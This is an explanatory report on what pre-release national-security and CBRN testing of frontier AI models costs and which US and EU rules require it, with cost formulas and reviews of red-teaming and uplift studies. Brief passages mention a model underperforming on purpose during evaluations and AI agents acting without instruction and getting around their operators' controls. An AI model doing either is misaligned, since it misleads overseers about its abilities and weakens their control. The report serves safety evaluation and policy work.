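# What it costs to test AI models for national-security and CBRN risks before release, and who can afford it

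## What is tested before release, and what counts as a cost of compliance?

Pre-deployment testing measures an AI model's dangerous abilities and the strength of its safeguards before the developer releases it. National-security testing covers two kinds of risk. Cyber risk is the chance that a model helps someone attack computer systems or carries out the attack itself. CBRN risk is the chance that it helps someone make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Most of the effort goes into frontier models, which are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Their developers do much of the testing in-house and use outside evaluators for some of it.

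Testers check whether a model can do dangerous tasks and, if it can, whether its safeguards keep that capability from people who would misuse it. These safeguards are training the model to refuse, filtering its inputs and outputs, and monitoring its use.

Test results determine what a developer builds next, and so what it spends. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), major developers assess new models before release to find out whether they need extra safeguards. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under a stricter safety level even though tests had not definitely shown that the model had reached the company's threshold for CBRN ability, because it could not rule out that more testing would show this. After an inconclusive test, a developer therefore has to pay for more testing, pay for the safeguards, or delay the release.

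### The usual order of work

*Frontier Capability Assessments*, published by the Frontier Model Forum, a trade body of large AI developers, gives the fullest public description of industry practice. An assessment starts with a threat model, in which domain experts describe how an attack might unfold, who might attempt it, and at which steps they would get stuck. Testers use those steps to decide what to measure.

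Automated question sets come next because they take only days. Testers run the new model through benchmarks in biology, chemistry or computer security and compare its scores with those of an earlier model that the developer already judged safe to release. The Frontier Model Forum considers this comparison often sufficient for a model that is well behind the frontier or only slightly better than its predecessor. Some developers skip even this step for models trained with little computing power. A developer whose models trail the leaders may therefore never have to pay for the expensive stages.

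If the scores come near a level of concern, the developer turns to expert red-teaming, in which specialists deliberately try to make the model behave dangerously on the hard steps in the threat model. The red-teaming, further automated tests and expert review together take from a few days to a couple of weeks, or longer if something worrying turns up.

Neither method shows what a person could do with the model's answers. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, point out that red-team exercises tend to stop once harmful content appears, and rarely check what the same person could have done with a search engine. An uplift study measures this by comparing how well people do a task with and without the model's help. Such studies can take months to plan, run and analyse, so a developer cannot sensibly repeat one for every release. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest using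 benchmark scores to predict uplift for minor new versions, and running human trials only as spot checks or when the predicted uplift is alarming.

In safeguard tests, red-teamers attack the release version of the model to see whether its refusals and filters hold. When they break a safeguard, the developer repairs it and the red-teamers try again. Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute described this cycle in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Safeguard testing is hard to budget because nobody knows in advance how many rounds there will be.

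In the last stage, managers with the authority to stop a launch decide whether to release the model, restrict it, add safeguards or hold it back. They are usually not the people who ran the tests. In practice, the stages overlap, and some developers begin a limited release while the slower tests are still running.

A short testing campaign costs less, but it isn't necessarily a good one. Some testers told Axios that they now get days with a model where they once got weeks (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026). Outside evaluators with three weeks or less usually lack the time to design new tests or rerun failed ones, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). The costs of two campaigns are therefore comparable only if the testing was roughly equal in depth.

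### Why testers need a model with its safeguards reduced

A model may score badly on a virology test because it doesn't know the answers or because it refuses to give them. Suppose a model declines 60 of 100 questions and gets 35 of the other 40 right, for a score of 35%. If it would do equally well on the questions it declined, its real ability is about 88%, and a tester who saw only the 35% score would badly underestimate the risk.

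For testing, developers keep a version of the model with its refusals weakened or removed, known as a "low-refusal" or "helpful-only" model. The Frontier Model Forum reasons that ordinary safety training hides abilities that even people with few resources could currently bring out, so testers should measure those hidden abilities. Outside evaluators need the same access. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators who can use only the public version face guardrails that hide the upper limit of the model's ability, and usage limits that can leave too few runs for sound statistics.

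This version costs money to make and more to guard, because a dishonest tester or a thief would have a model that no longer refuses. Testers also have to pay for elicitation, which means using prompts, tools and computing to bring out a model's full ability. The Forum advises matching what a realistic adversary could achieve. This is sensible, but it leaves the stopping point to judgement, since a tester can nearly always spend more and perhaps find more.

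Testers also need the model as it will be released, with its filters, because they can't judge the safeguards using the reduced-safeguard version. The developer therefore has to support both versions at once.

### Compliance cost is an increment

When a law requires testing, it is tempting to treat the developer's whole testing bill as the cost of the law. People who cost regulation for a living don't do this. The OECD (2014), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, advises governments to measure the cost of a rule against a "base case": what firms would have done if the rule had never existed. For testing, that gives

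C = T(rule) − T(anyway)

where C is the compliance cost, T(rule) is what the developer spends on testing with the rule in force, and T(anyway) is what it would have spent over the same period without the rule.

In the OECD's example, a thousand firms file four reports a year at $200 each, and a new rule requires twelve. Their annual spending on reports rises from $800,000 to $2.4 million, so the rule costs them $1.6 million a year. Under Australia's *Regulatory Burden Measurement Framework* (Office of Impact Analysis, 2024), for example, a law requiring airports to fence their perimeters adds no burden if they would normally do so anyway. In guidance on past cases, Britain's Regulatory Policy Committee (RPC, 2020) likewise compares a policy with what would happen without it, including firms' voluntary activity.

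Now take two invented AI developers that face the same testing law.

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Testing with the rule in force | $10 million | $10 million |
| Testing it would do anyway | $9 million | $2 million |
| Compliance cost | $1 million | $8 million |

Developer A already ran expert red-teaming and human trials under its own safety policy, so the law adds only an outside check. Before the law, Developer B ran little more than automated question sets. Both now spend the same total on testing, but the law added eight times as much to B's costs as to A's.

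The bottom row is the figure for judging the effect of the law, but whether a company can afford to test at all depends on the top row, because A still has to find $10 million even if it would have chosen to spend most of it anyway. Many arguments about the burden of AI testing confuse the two figures.

The weak point of the formula is T(anyway), which nobody can observe. Developers' promises are the obvious evidence, but they are too loose to establish what a developer would have paid for without a law. Twelve companies have published safety frameworks, which tie a model's measured abilities to safeguards and release decisions. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all twelve against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. Phrases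 like "may consider" and "as appropriate" qualify some of the most important commitments, and some commitments have weakened between versions. The scores grade the documents rather than what developers spend.

The base case also changes over time. The OECD wants it to look forward, without assuming that today's practice continues. The compliance cost of a given rule shrinks over time if more capable models would lead developers to test more for their own reasons, and grows if competition would have led them to test less. Voluntary pledges further complicate the base case. In September 2026 six large AI companies promised, in a document unveiled by President Trump, to monitor their systems' capabilities and work with an independent auditor or evaluator, as NPR reported. Since no law compels that spending, it belongs under T(anyway), though the pledge may not be entirely voluntary if the companies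 signed it because they expected regulation.

### Fixed costs and recurring costs

A developer pays for some things once and for others again and again. Building a test and fitting out a secure facility are fixed costs. Permanent staff and upkeep recur every year, whatever the developer releases. Computing, expert hours and trial participants recur with each model tested. The yearly bill is then

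annual cost = F/L + Y + n × M

with F the fixed outlay, L the years it lasts, Y the yearly running cost, n the number of models tested in a year, and M the cost per model.

The $10 million in the table could consist of $1.5 million a year for a fixed outlay of $6 million spread over four years, $0.5 million in yearly running costs, and $8 million for four models at $2 million each. The average would be $2.5 million per model. A developer with the same setup but only one release a year would spend $4 million, or 60% more per model, because it couldn't spread the fixed outlay and running costs over several models.

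The annual cost depends heavily on L, the number of years over which the cost is spread. The Office of Impact Analysis normally averages costs over ten years, which would put the $6 million at $0.6 million a year. The OECD prefers to use the equipment's useful life and notes that software can become obsolete within a few years. A shorter life is surely more realistic for AI tests, because once the best models score near the top of a benchmark, it no longer distinguishes between them and developers have to write a harder one. If tests that cost $6 million last only two years, the annual cost is $3 million. Replacing them may also cost more than the original $6 million. Axios reported that building accurate benchmarks for security skills is becoming prohibitively expensive as larger tests consume more computing.

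A secure room may be used for more than the required tests. The OECD's approach to shared equipment is to report the full cost and, separately, the part that the rule caused.

### What the testing bill leaves out

Running safeguards is a separate expense from testing them. OpenAI put the extra computing for its new safety monitoring at about 20%, as reported by Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. Monitoring continues for as long as there is activity to monitor, while a test campaign ends. Including monitoring in the testing budget would greatly overstate the cost of testing.

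Legal and reporting costs should also be listed separately. Lawyers interpret the rule, and staff write up results, keep records and answer the regulator. Official manuals draw this boundary differently. The OECD separates the cost of supplying information from the "substantive" cost of meeting a requirement, whereas the Australian office counts "costs of conducting tests" as administrative costs, along with record-keeping. Here, testing means the tests themselves and the work needed to run them, including the easily overlooked work of the developer's own employees who set up access for outside evaluators and supervise them. Charnock and colleagues expect this work to strain some companies, because few people have the experience and those who do are busy.

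Delay is harder to classify as a compliance cost. Under the Australian method, lost sales count only while a business that is otherwise ready to trade waits for the government. If approval takes six months but the product needs another four months of work anyway, only two months of lost sales count. If a launch slips because the developer's own tests ran long, the lost sales would not count, even though the company still loses the revenue.

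### Where the figures come from

Developers describe their testing methods, sometimes at length, but rarely publish their testing budgets. The cost figures in the following sections are therefore of three kinds, which differ in reliability.

A reported price is an amount that someone charged, paid, offered or budgeted for a specific piece of work. It is the most reliable kind of cost figure, but it may cover only one test or contract.

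A published estimate is a calculation of what the work should cost. *EU AI Act Compliance Cost Analysis* (2023), by the policy group The Future Society, puts the cost of complying with the strictest version of the EU's proposed rules for general-purpose models at 0.07% to 1.34% of the total investment in a model, or $70,000 to $1.34 million on an investment of $100 million. The memo dates from December 2023, covers all the obligations rather than testing alone, and argues for stricter rules, so it is better evidence of how such estimates work than of what testing costs now.

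The third kind is arithmetic, such as multiplying a published day rate by a plausible number of days. It can show the rough size of a bill where no developer has disclosed one, but its accuracy depends on the assumptions used. Where a figure is arithmetic, the text gives the inputs so that readers can redo the sum with different ones, such as thirty expert days instead of ten.

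## Who must test, and what do the rules and agreements require?

As of early December 2026, no US law requires developers to submit a model for government testing, or to pass any test, before release. Federal testing is voluntary. California requires the largest developers to publish how they handle catastrophic risks, and similar laws take effect in New York and Illinois at the start of 2027. The European Union's AI Act goes further by requiring developers of the most powerful models to evaluate them for serious risks.

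The cost of a rule depends heavily on the work it requires. A duty to test can mean paying for benchmarks, red-teaming and perhaps human trials. A duty to disclose means publishing how the developer tests and what it found, which is much cheaper if the developer already tests. An outside auditor checks whether the developer followed its own plan, and can do this without rerunning the tests.

| Instrument | Binding? | Risks covered | Developers reached | Main demand |
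|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreements with CAISI, the federal testing centre | No | National-security risks in general | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI | Access for government testers |
| Executive Order 14409 | No | Cyber | Any that volunteer | Government access for up to 30 days |
| White House accord | No | Cyber, biological and chemical, among others | Six signatories | Internal monitoring and an outside audit |
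| California SB 53 | Yes, since January 2026 | CBRN, cyberattacks, loss of control | Frontier developers, with most duties above $500 million in revenue | Disclosure |
| New York RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | Much as in California | Above $500 million in revenue | Disclosure |
| Illinois SB 315 | From the start of 2027 | Much as in California | Above $500 million in revenue | Disclosure and audit |
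| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Yes, since August 2025 | Systemic risks, including CBRN and cyber | Models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations | Testing |
| American AI Security Act | Pending bill | Cyber, chemical, biological, radiological | Developers of "covered foundation models" | Government testing before release |
| FRONTIER Act | Pending bill | CBRN, cyber, loss of control | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties for big spenders | Disclosure, audit and outside assessment |

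### Federal testing depends on consent

The main federal tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards institute, NIST. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. In September, President Trump had told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

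Anthropic and OpenAI were the first to sign. Their agreements gave NIST access to major new models before and after public release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026, bringing the number of developers to five. By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supply models with reduced safeguards for this work, and the agreements allow testing in classified environments.

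The public learns little from these tests. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Anthropic and OpenAI agreements contained no provision for publishing anything about the tests, and that some frontier companies had no agreement.

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, created a second voluntary route. It directs agencies to build a classified benchmark of models' cyber abilities, which the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses to decide whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask about a model that is still in development. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The developer and the government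 choose those partners together. The public launch may come later than the partners' early access, and any wait delays sales.

The order expressly does not authorise a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new models. It also covers only cyber ability, so a model that could guide someone through making a pathogen but was poor at hacking would fall outside it. Federal testing for CBRN risks therefore rests on the CAISI agreements, which are not limited to cyber.

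The Congressional Research Service says the order could miss dangerous models if major developers decline to take part, the criteria for a covered model are too narrow, or the review is too short to find the problem. The order also provides no new money and leaves unclear what resources agencies will have for the benchmark.

Developers outside the talks can't read the framework's terms. A White House official said the government had finished the framework by its August deadline (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). The White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). It was still unpublished in September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). The benchmark is also classified, so a developer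 budgeting for 2027 can't tell from public documents whether its next model is likely to qualify.

Developers may be less free to refuse voluntary testing than they appear, because the administration can restrict their models in other ways. The Congressional Research Service notes that it required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that it also placed export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and later lifted them. Neither step needed a law on testing, and both give other developers a reason to offer the government early access to their models.

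### The White House accord

On 29 September six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page of voluntary commitments. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), each company is to monitor its models during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. An internal team makes sure the monitoring works, an external auditor provides another check, and a board committee oversees compliance. The president called the arrangement "self-policing".

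After a meeting on 3 December, the White House said the companies would form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have a board committee review compliance by the same day.

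The signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now includes xAI. Meta and Nvidia are not among the five developers with CAISI agreements, while Microsoft has an agreement but did not sign the accord. The accord covers biological and chemical threats, which the executive order does not, but its requirements are looser. A company could meet them with a thorough programme of expert red-teaming or a modest set of automated checks, as long as its auditor accepted the choice.

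NIST, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency have also published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during training and testing in which AI agents act without instruction and get around their operators' controls, ExecutiveGov reports. The agencies advise developers to watch for unexpected activity, shut it down, confirm that the agents are contained before resuming work, and notify the government. A developer that follows the practices will need people to monitor its test runs, which adds to the cost of testing.

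### State laws mostly require a published plan

California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53, 2025) applies to frontier developers, defined as those that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties fall on large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. When they release a new model, they must also publish a report summarizing their risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Other frontier developers must publish a more basic report. Penalties run up to $1 million per violation.

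The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The definition covers harm that a model causes by giving expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. Developers therefore have to address both CBRN and cyber risks in their frameworks.

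*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the law's approach as trusting companies to design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies gain the power to verify their claims. The law does not list the tests companies must run or set a score that a model must stay below. California still has to settle how detailed the frameworks must be and which companies the policy should cover. Those decisions could change the cost of compliance considerably without any change to the statute.

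New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and large developers must register with the state by then. It applies to developers above the same $500 million revenue threshold, according to The Paypers (2026), a payments-industry publication. Developers must publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, and must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. A first violation can cost $1 million and later ones $3 million.

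Illinois's SB 315 has similar requirements and also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), it is the only one of the three state laws that requires independent audits of safety compliance. A bill in the New York State Senate would introduce a "third party verifier", hired by the developer, to check whether the developer is complying with its own framework.

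An audit of this kind is only as demanding as the framework it checks. If the framework commits the developer to a human uplift trial for every major model, the auditor can ask for the results, but there is nothing to check if it says only that the developer "may consider" a trial. These laws also give companies some reason to write less detailed frameworks, because a detailed promise can expose them to penalties that a vague one would not. Existing frameworks scored poorly in the assessment by Stelling and colleagues, so many companies may be able to comply without much new testing.

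For the largest developers, the cost of complying with the state laws is probably mostly documents, lawyers, incident reporting and, in Illinois, auditors. These developers would probably have paid for most of the testing without the laws.

### The European Union requires evaluations

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act imposes the clearest binding duty to test. It applies to general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", currently those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the California threshold. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that developers must evaluate these models, assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The duties took effect in August 2025. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million,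 whichever is higher.

The article is vague about what counts as an adequate evaluation. The details are in the Safety and Security chapter of a Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Signing the Code is voluntary, but regulators presume that companies that follow it comply with the Act. A company that doesn't sign has to show compliance in some other way. Meta said it would not sign, while Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI expressed support.

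Signatories must always assess CBRN threats, cyber offence, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Before releasing a new model or making a significant update, they work through these steps:

1. Identify the risks and write scenarios for how each might lead to harm.
2. Run state-of-the-art evaluations, which may include benchmarks, red-teaming and human uplift studies.
3. Estimate how likely and how severe each risk is.
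4. Compare the estimates with limits that the company set in advance.
5. If a risk exceeds its limit, add safeguards and assess again.

Companies should release a model only when every risk is within its limit. They have considerable freedom because they choose the limits themselves, but they aren't supposed to change a limit because a launch is close.

The Code also calls for independent external evaluators to test the model, which could be costly for a developer that has always tested in-house. A developer can skip the external evaluation if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already gone through the full process, or if the developer searched properly for a qualified evaluator and could not find one. Under the first exception, a company that releases frequent small updates need not pay outsiders each time. Small and medium-sized companies can comply in simplified ways,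 but they must still assess the risks.

In 2025 CSET judged the chapter to be far more rigorous than industry practice, and cited a finding that fewer than half of the firms under review reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as bioterrorism or cyberterrorism. For the other firms, compliance could cost nearly as much as an entire testing programme. CSET also thought it unlikely that developers would train separate models for different jurisdictions, because models of this size are so expensive. If so, companies will sell the same model in the United States that they test for Europe, and Americans will also benefit from the testing that the European rule requires.

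### Congress has two main proposals

Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November. It would replace the voluntary federal approach with compulsory review, according to MeriTalk, a government-technology news outlet. Before releasing a covered model, a developer would have to give the NSA access to it, along with information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would have 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension, to look for abilities that could enable serious cyber threats or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

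The developer could generally release the model only after acting on the NSA's recommendations, although it could also go ahead if the government missed its deadline. Each substantial modification would trigger a new review, so a developer that released one model and substantially modified it three times in a year would go through four reviews. The Commerce Department would write the detailed regulations. Gottheimer argues that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to conduct these reviews in place of the government. The bill is with the House Energy and Commerce and Intelligence committees.

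The other proposal relies on audits. It began in June as the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. The draft would have required large frontier developers to hire licensed "independent verification organisations" for audits and assessments twice a year, as DLA Piper explains. The sponsors then split the draft, and in July its safety provisions became a separate U.S. House bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

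The FRONTIER Act sorts developers by how much they earn and spend over 36 months. The *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office sets out the tiers:

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Transparency reports and incident reports |
| Large | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending | A published framework and an annual independent audit |
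| Very large | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Ongoing assessment by a licensed verification organisation |

Developers in each tier also have the duties of the tiers below. This is easier on mid-sized developers than the June draft, since only very large ones would have to pay for the licensed assessor. AI spending includes evaluation, so a developer's testing budget would count towards the thresholds.

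The bill would also address thin frameworks by having a new under secretary of commerce set minimum requirements for them. Each violation could carry a penalty of up to $1 million a day. If a model presented an imminent catastrophic risk, the commerce secretary could suspend its development or release, and defying that order could carry a penalty of $10 million a day.

As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would also override the California, New York and Illinois laws on frontier safety. Trahan is now reworking the bill to override only less stringent state laws, and she may proceed without Obernolte, according to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing in November and a floor vote in December. If the bill does not pass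 before the new Congress convenes in January, it will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it in a House and Senate with Democratic majorities.

Other bills are less developed or less concerned with testing. S. 2938, a 2025 U.S. Senate bill, would require developers to take part in an evaluation programme run by the Energy Department. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of advanced systems to maintain a way to shut them down, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

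### How the thresholds sort developers

Some of these rules use revenue to decide who is covered, some use computing power, and the FRONTIER Act also uses spending. The choice of measure matters most for companies that train large models before they have many customers. The following example uses three hypothetical developers that sell their models in Europe and across the United States.

| | Developer P | Developer Q | Developer R |
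|---|---|---|---|
| Operations used to train its largest model | 3 × 10²⁵ | 2 × 10²⁶ | 2 × 10²⁶ |
| Annual revenue | $40 million | $200 million | $10 billion |
| AI spending over three years | $300 million | $2 billion | $40 billion |
| EU duty to evaluate | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| California's SB 53 | Nothing | Basic report | Framework and full report |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Nothing | Framework and annual audit | The same, plus a licensed assessor |

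Developer Q shows how the American revenue and spending tests differ. It has less than half the revenue needed to count as large in California, but its $2 billion in spending would make it large under the federal bill. The spending test rests on the assumption that a company able to spend $2 billion on AI can also afford an audit.

Developer P, which brings in $40 million a year, has no duties under SB 53 and would have none under the FRONTIER Act, but European law requires it to evaluate its model for systemic risks. Simplified compliance may reduce the paperwork, but it does not lower the cost of hiring biologists or security specialists, and P would need much the same expertise as R to do the evaluations well.

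## What does it cost to test for biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear risks?

Testing a model for CBRN risks can take a developer a few days or most of a year. Running an automated question set is quick and cheap. Putting novices in a laboratory to see whether a model helps them costs perhaps a million dollars, and a trial large enough to detect a modest effect could cost more than ten times that.

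These studies tend to report head counts and hours rather than prices. The calculations below therefore assume wages of $150 an hour for a specialist and $20 an hour for a novice participant. Both are round numbers, not quoted rates.

| Method | Who does the work | Time | Rough cost (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated question set | Specialists write it, engineers run it | Days to run | $480,000 to write once, little to run |
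| Expert red-teaming | Specialists in each domain | Days to a couple of weeks | $240,000 for all four domains |
| Uplift study on paper | Hundreds of novices, dozens of expert graders | Months | $540,000 to $750,000 for all four domains |
| Uplift study in a laboratory | About 150 novices, laboratory staff, outside experts | About eight months from first session to publication | More than $930,000 for biology alone |

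### Question sets cost most to write

SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, wrote the Virology Capabilities Test, and experts checked it. The test has 322 questions about solving practical problems in virus research, many of them built around original photographs and microscope images. Nemesys Insights, a firm that specialises in bacterial threats, produced a second set of about 1,000 prompts on those threats, arranged by the steps an attacker would have to complete. An industry-backed fund supported both sets, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF*.

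If each of the 322 virology questions took ten specialist hours to write and check, at $150 an hour, the whole set would have cost $483,000. Safety teams, regulators and academics can all use it, which spreads the cost. If they run it on twenty models before it becomes too easy, it comes to about $24,000 per model. A developer that wrote a private set of the same size and used it on four models would pay about $121,000 per model. Developers can save a little more by running a subset of the questions first and the rest only if the early scores come near a level of concern, a practice the Frontier Model Forum describes.

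A low score can be good evidence of safety. If experts agree that novices would get stuck at laboratory technique, and a model with its refusals removed performs well below an expert on questions about technique, the model probably won't help novices enough to succeed. The Forum accepts this reasoning but lists several ways it can fail. The testers may have prompted the model badly, the model may have underperformed on purpose, or the experts may have picked the wrong obstacle. Somebody could also combine two models that are each too weak alone, or give the model better tools a few months later.

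### Red-teaming needs different specialists for each domain

Specialists can follow up on a model's odd answers, which a fixed question set can't do. But a virologist is little help in testing for radiological risks, so each domain adds the cost of its own specialists. Five specialists in each of the four domains, working for two weeks, would put in 1,600 hours and cost $240,000. Testing biology alone would cost $60,000.

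The specialists have to question each new model, so they can reuse little of this work. They can, though, keep their description of how an attack might unfold and turn their best questions into automated tests.

Red-teaming can show that a model is capable of giving a dangerous answer, but specialists are a poor stand-in for novices because they notice when the model is wrong and know what to ask next. Biosecurity experts also differ widely over how much risk AI adds, according to Vaccaro and colleagues, so two panels reading the same transcript could reasonably give a developer different advice.

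### Uplift studies on paper

In a paper study, novices write plans for an attack, some with the model's help and some with only a search engine. Experts grade the plans without knowing which ones had the model's help. Nobody carries out the plans. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the largest such studies, in which a team from Amazon and Nemesys Insights tested an unreleased model across all four domains.

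Recruitment took a lot of work. The team invited more than 7,000 people and checked by hand each of the more than 2,000 who registered. Participants needed some scientific education but not too much, which for biology meant at least one relevant college course but no completed degree in the field. The team ended up with 527 usable participants, about a quarter of those it checked.

One group planned with the model from the start, a second planned without it, and a third planned without it and then used it to revise those plans. The team could therefore measure separately whether the model helped people write a plan from scratch and whether it helped them improve an existing one.

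Grading probably cost more than the participants did. Two technical experts and two experts in terrorism or security graded every plan, and one or two more stepped in when the grades were far apart. The group sizes add up to 709 plans, or between 2,836 and 4,254 gradings. At an hour each, the gradings would cost about $425,000 to $640,000. If each plan took a participant an eight-hour day, the participants would cost $113,000. Staff, recruitment and software would be extra. Gupta and colleagues name expert grading as a significant cost and an obstacle to larger studies. They suggest that AI systems could grade the plans first, with experts checking the results, though somebody would have to compare the AI's grades with fully human ones before relying on them.

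The supply of experts also limits grading. The study had 67 experts, and those who graded the technical side of the radiological plans were largely the same people who graded the nuclear ones. With eleven people covering both domains and splitting the work evenly, each would have graded at least 62 plans, about twice as many as each biologist. Several developers running such studies at once would probably compete for the same few people.

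The results differed sharply by domain:

| Domain | Share of sampled output rated expert-level or better | Met the study's standard for material uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 69% | No |
| Biological | 19% | No |
| Radiological | 68% | Yes |
| Nuclear | 26% | No |

After the radiological result, the developer retrained the model on examples aimed at the problem, updated its content filter and ran follow-up tests, in which the model no longer exceeded the limits. A developer planning a paper study should therefore budget for a second round of testing in case the first reveals a problem.

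The three negative results are weaker than they look. An improvement counted as material only if it was at least 10% of the grading scale and statistically significant for both new and revised plans, after a strict correction for the number of comparisons. Each group had only 35 to 49 people per domain. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend looser corrections for safety research, because overlooking a dangerous effect is worse than a false alarm. In the chemical domain, the model did help novices improve the operational side of existing plans, but not enough to meet the standard.

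There is especially little public evidence on nuclear risk. The study's nuclear scenario covered obtaining and moving material rather than building a device, and testing knowledge of weapon design soon involves classified information. Biology showed the least uplift of the four areas, which is a good reason not to test biology alone and assume the results apply to the other three.

A developer could reuse the scenarios, the grading guide and the contacts with experts. It might also reuse the plans written without the model, which were about half the total. That would save a lot of money, but only while people without the model still have roughly the same tools.

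### The laboratory trial

A person who writes a good plan may still be unable to carry it out. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of novices doing hands-on lab work.

The study recruited 153 people from the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. Random assignment gave 77 of them access to the internet and the leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked. The models ran without their safety classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous content. Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions between 26 June and 22 August 2025 at a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, equipped for moderately hazardous biological work.

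The participants worked on five tasks that stand in for the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using materials chosen to be safe. All of them received safety training and a four-hour course in using language models. They were then told only the goal of each task and had to work out which equipment and materials to use.

The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). So few people succeeded that the data are compatible with the models cutting the success rate to a quarter or raising it 2.6 times. If anything, the result was the opposite of the improvement that "uplift" implies, which is one reason *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids the term as a main label.

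Hong and colleagues then pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that a novice with a language model would be about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), and that there was about an 86% chance that the models helped at all. They chose this method after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main measure, which they had registered in advance.

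Other results also suggest a modest benefit. The group with language models was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the team tracked, and 69% of its members succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the other group. Yet both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because some laboratory skills are easier to learn by watching.

The trial needed many people besides its participants. Eight of the twelve authors collected data. Two coordinators carried samples so that the assessors wouldn't know which group each sample came from, an independent statistician made the random draw, and a three-person committee decided who had attended enough to count. Ten advisers with backgrounds in biosecurity, virology or national security reviewed the design and authorised publication.

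The Frontier Model Forum, the pandemic-prevention charity Sentinel Bio, and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation funded the study through grants. The Forum represents companies whose models were in the trial. Both the Forum and Sentinel Bio had a seat on the advisory board, although Hong and colleagues say that funders had no authority over the design. Participants earned an hourly wage and a bonus for finishing, but the methods section doesn't give the amounts. The Forum did not state the size of its grant when it announced the study.

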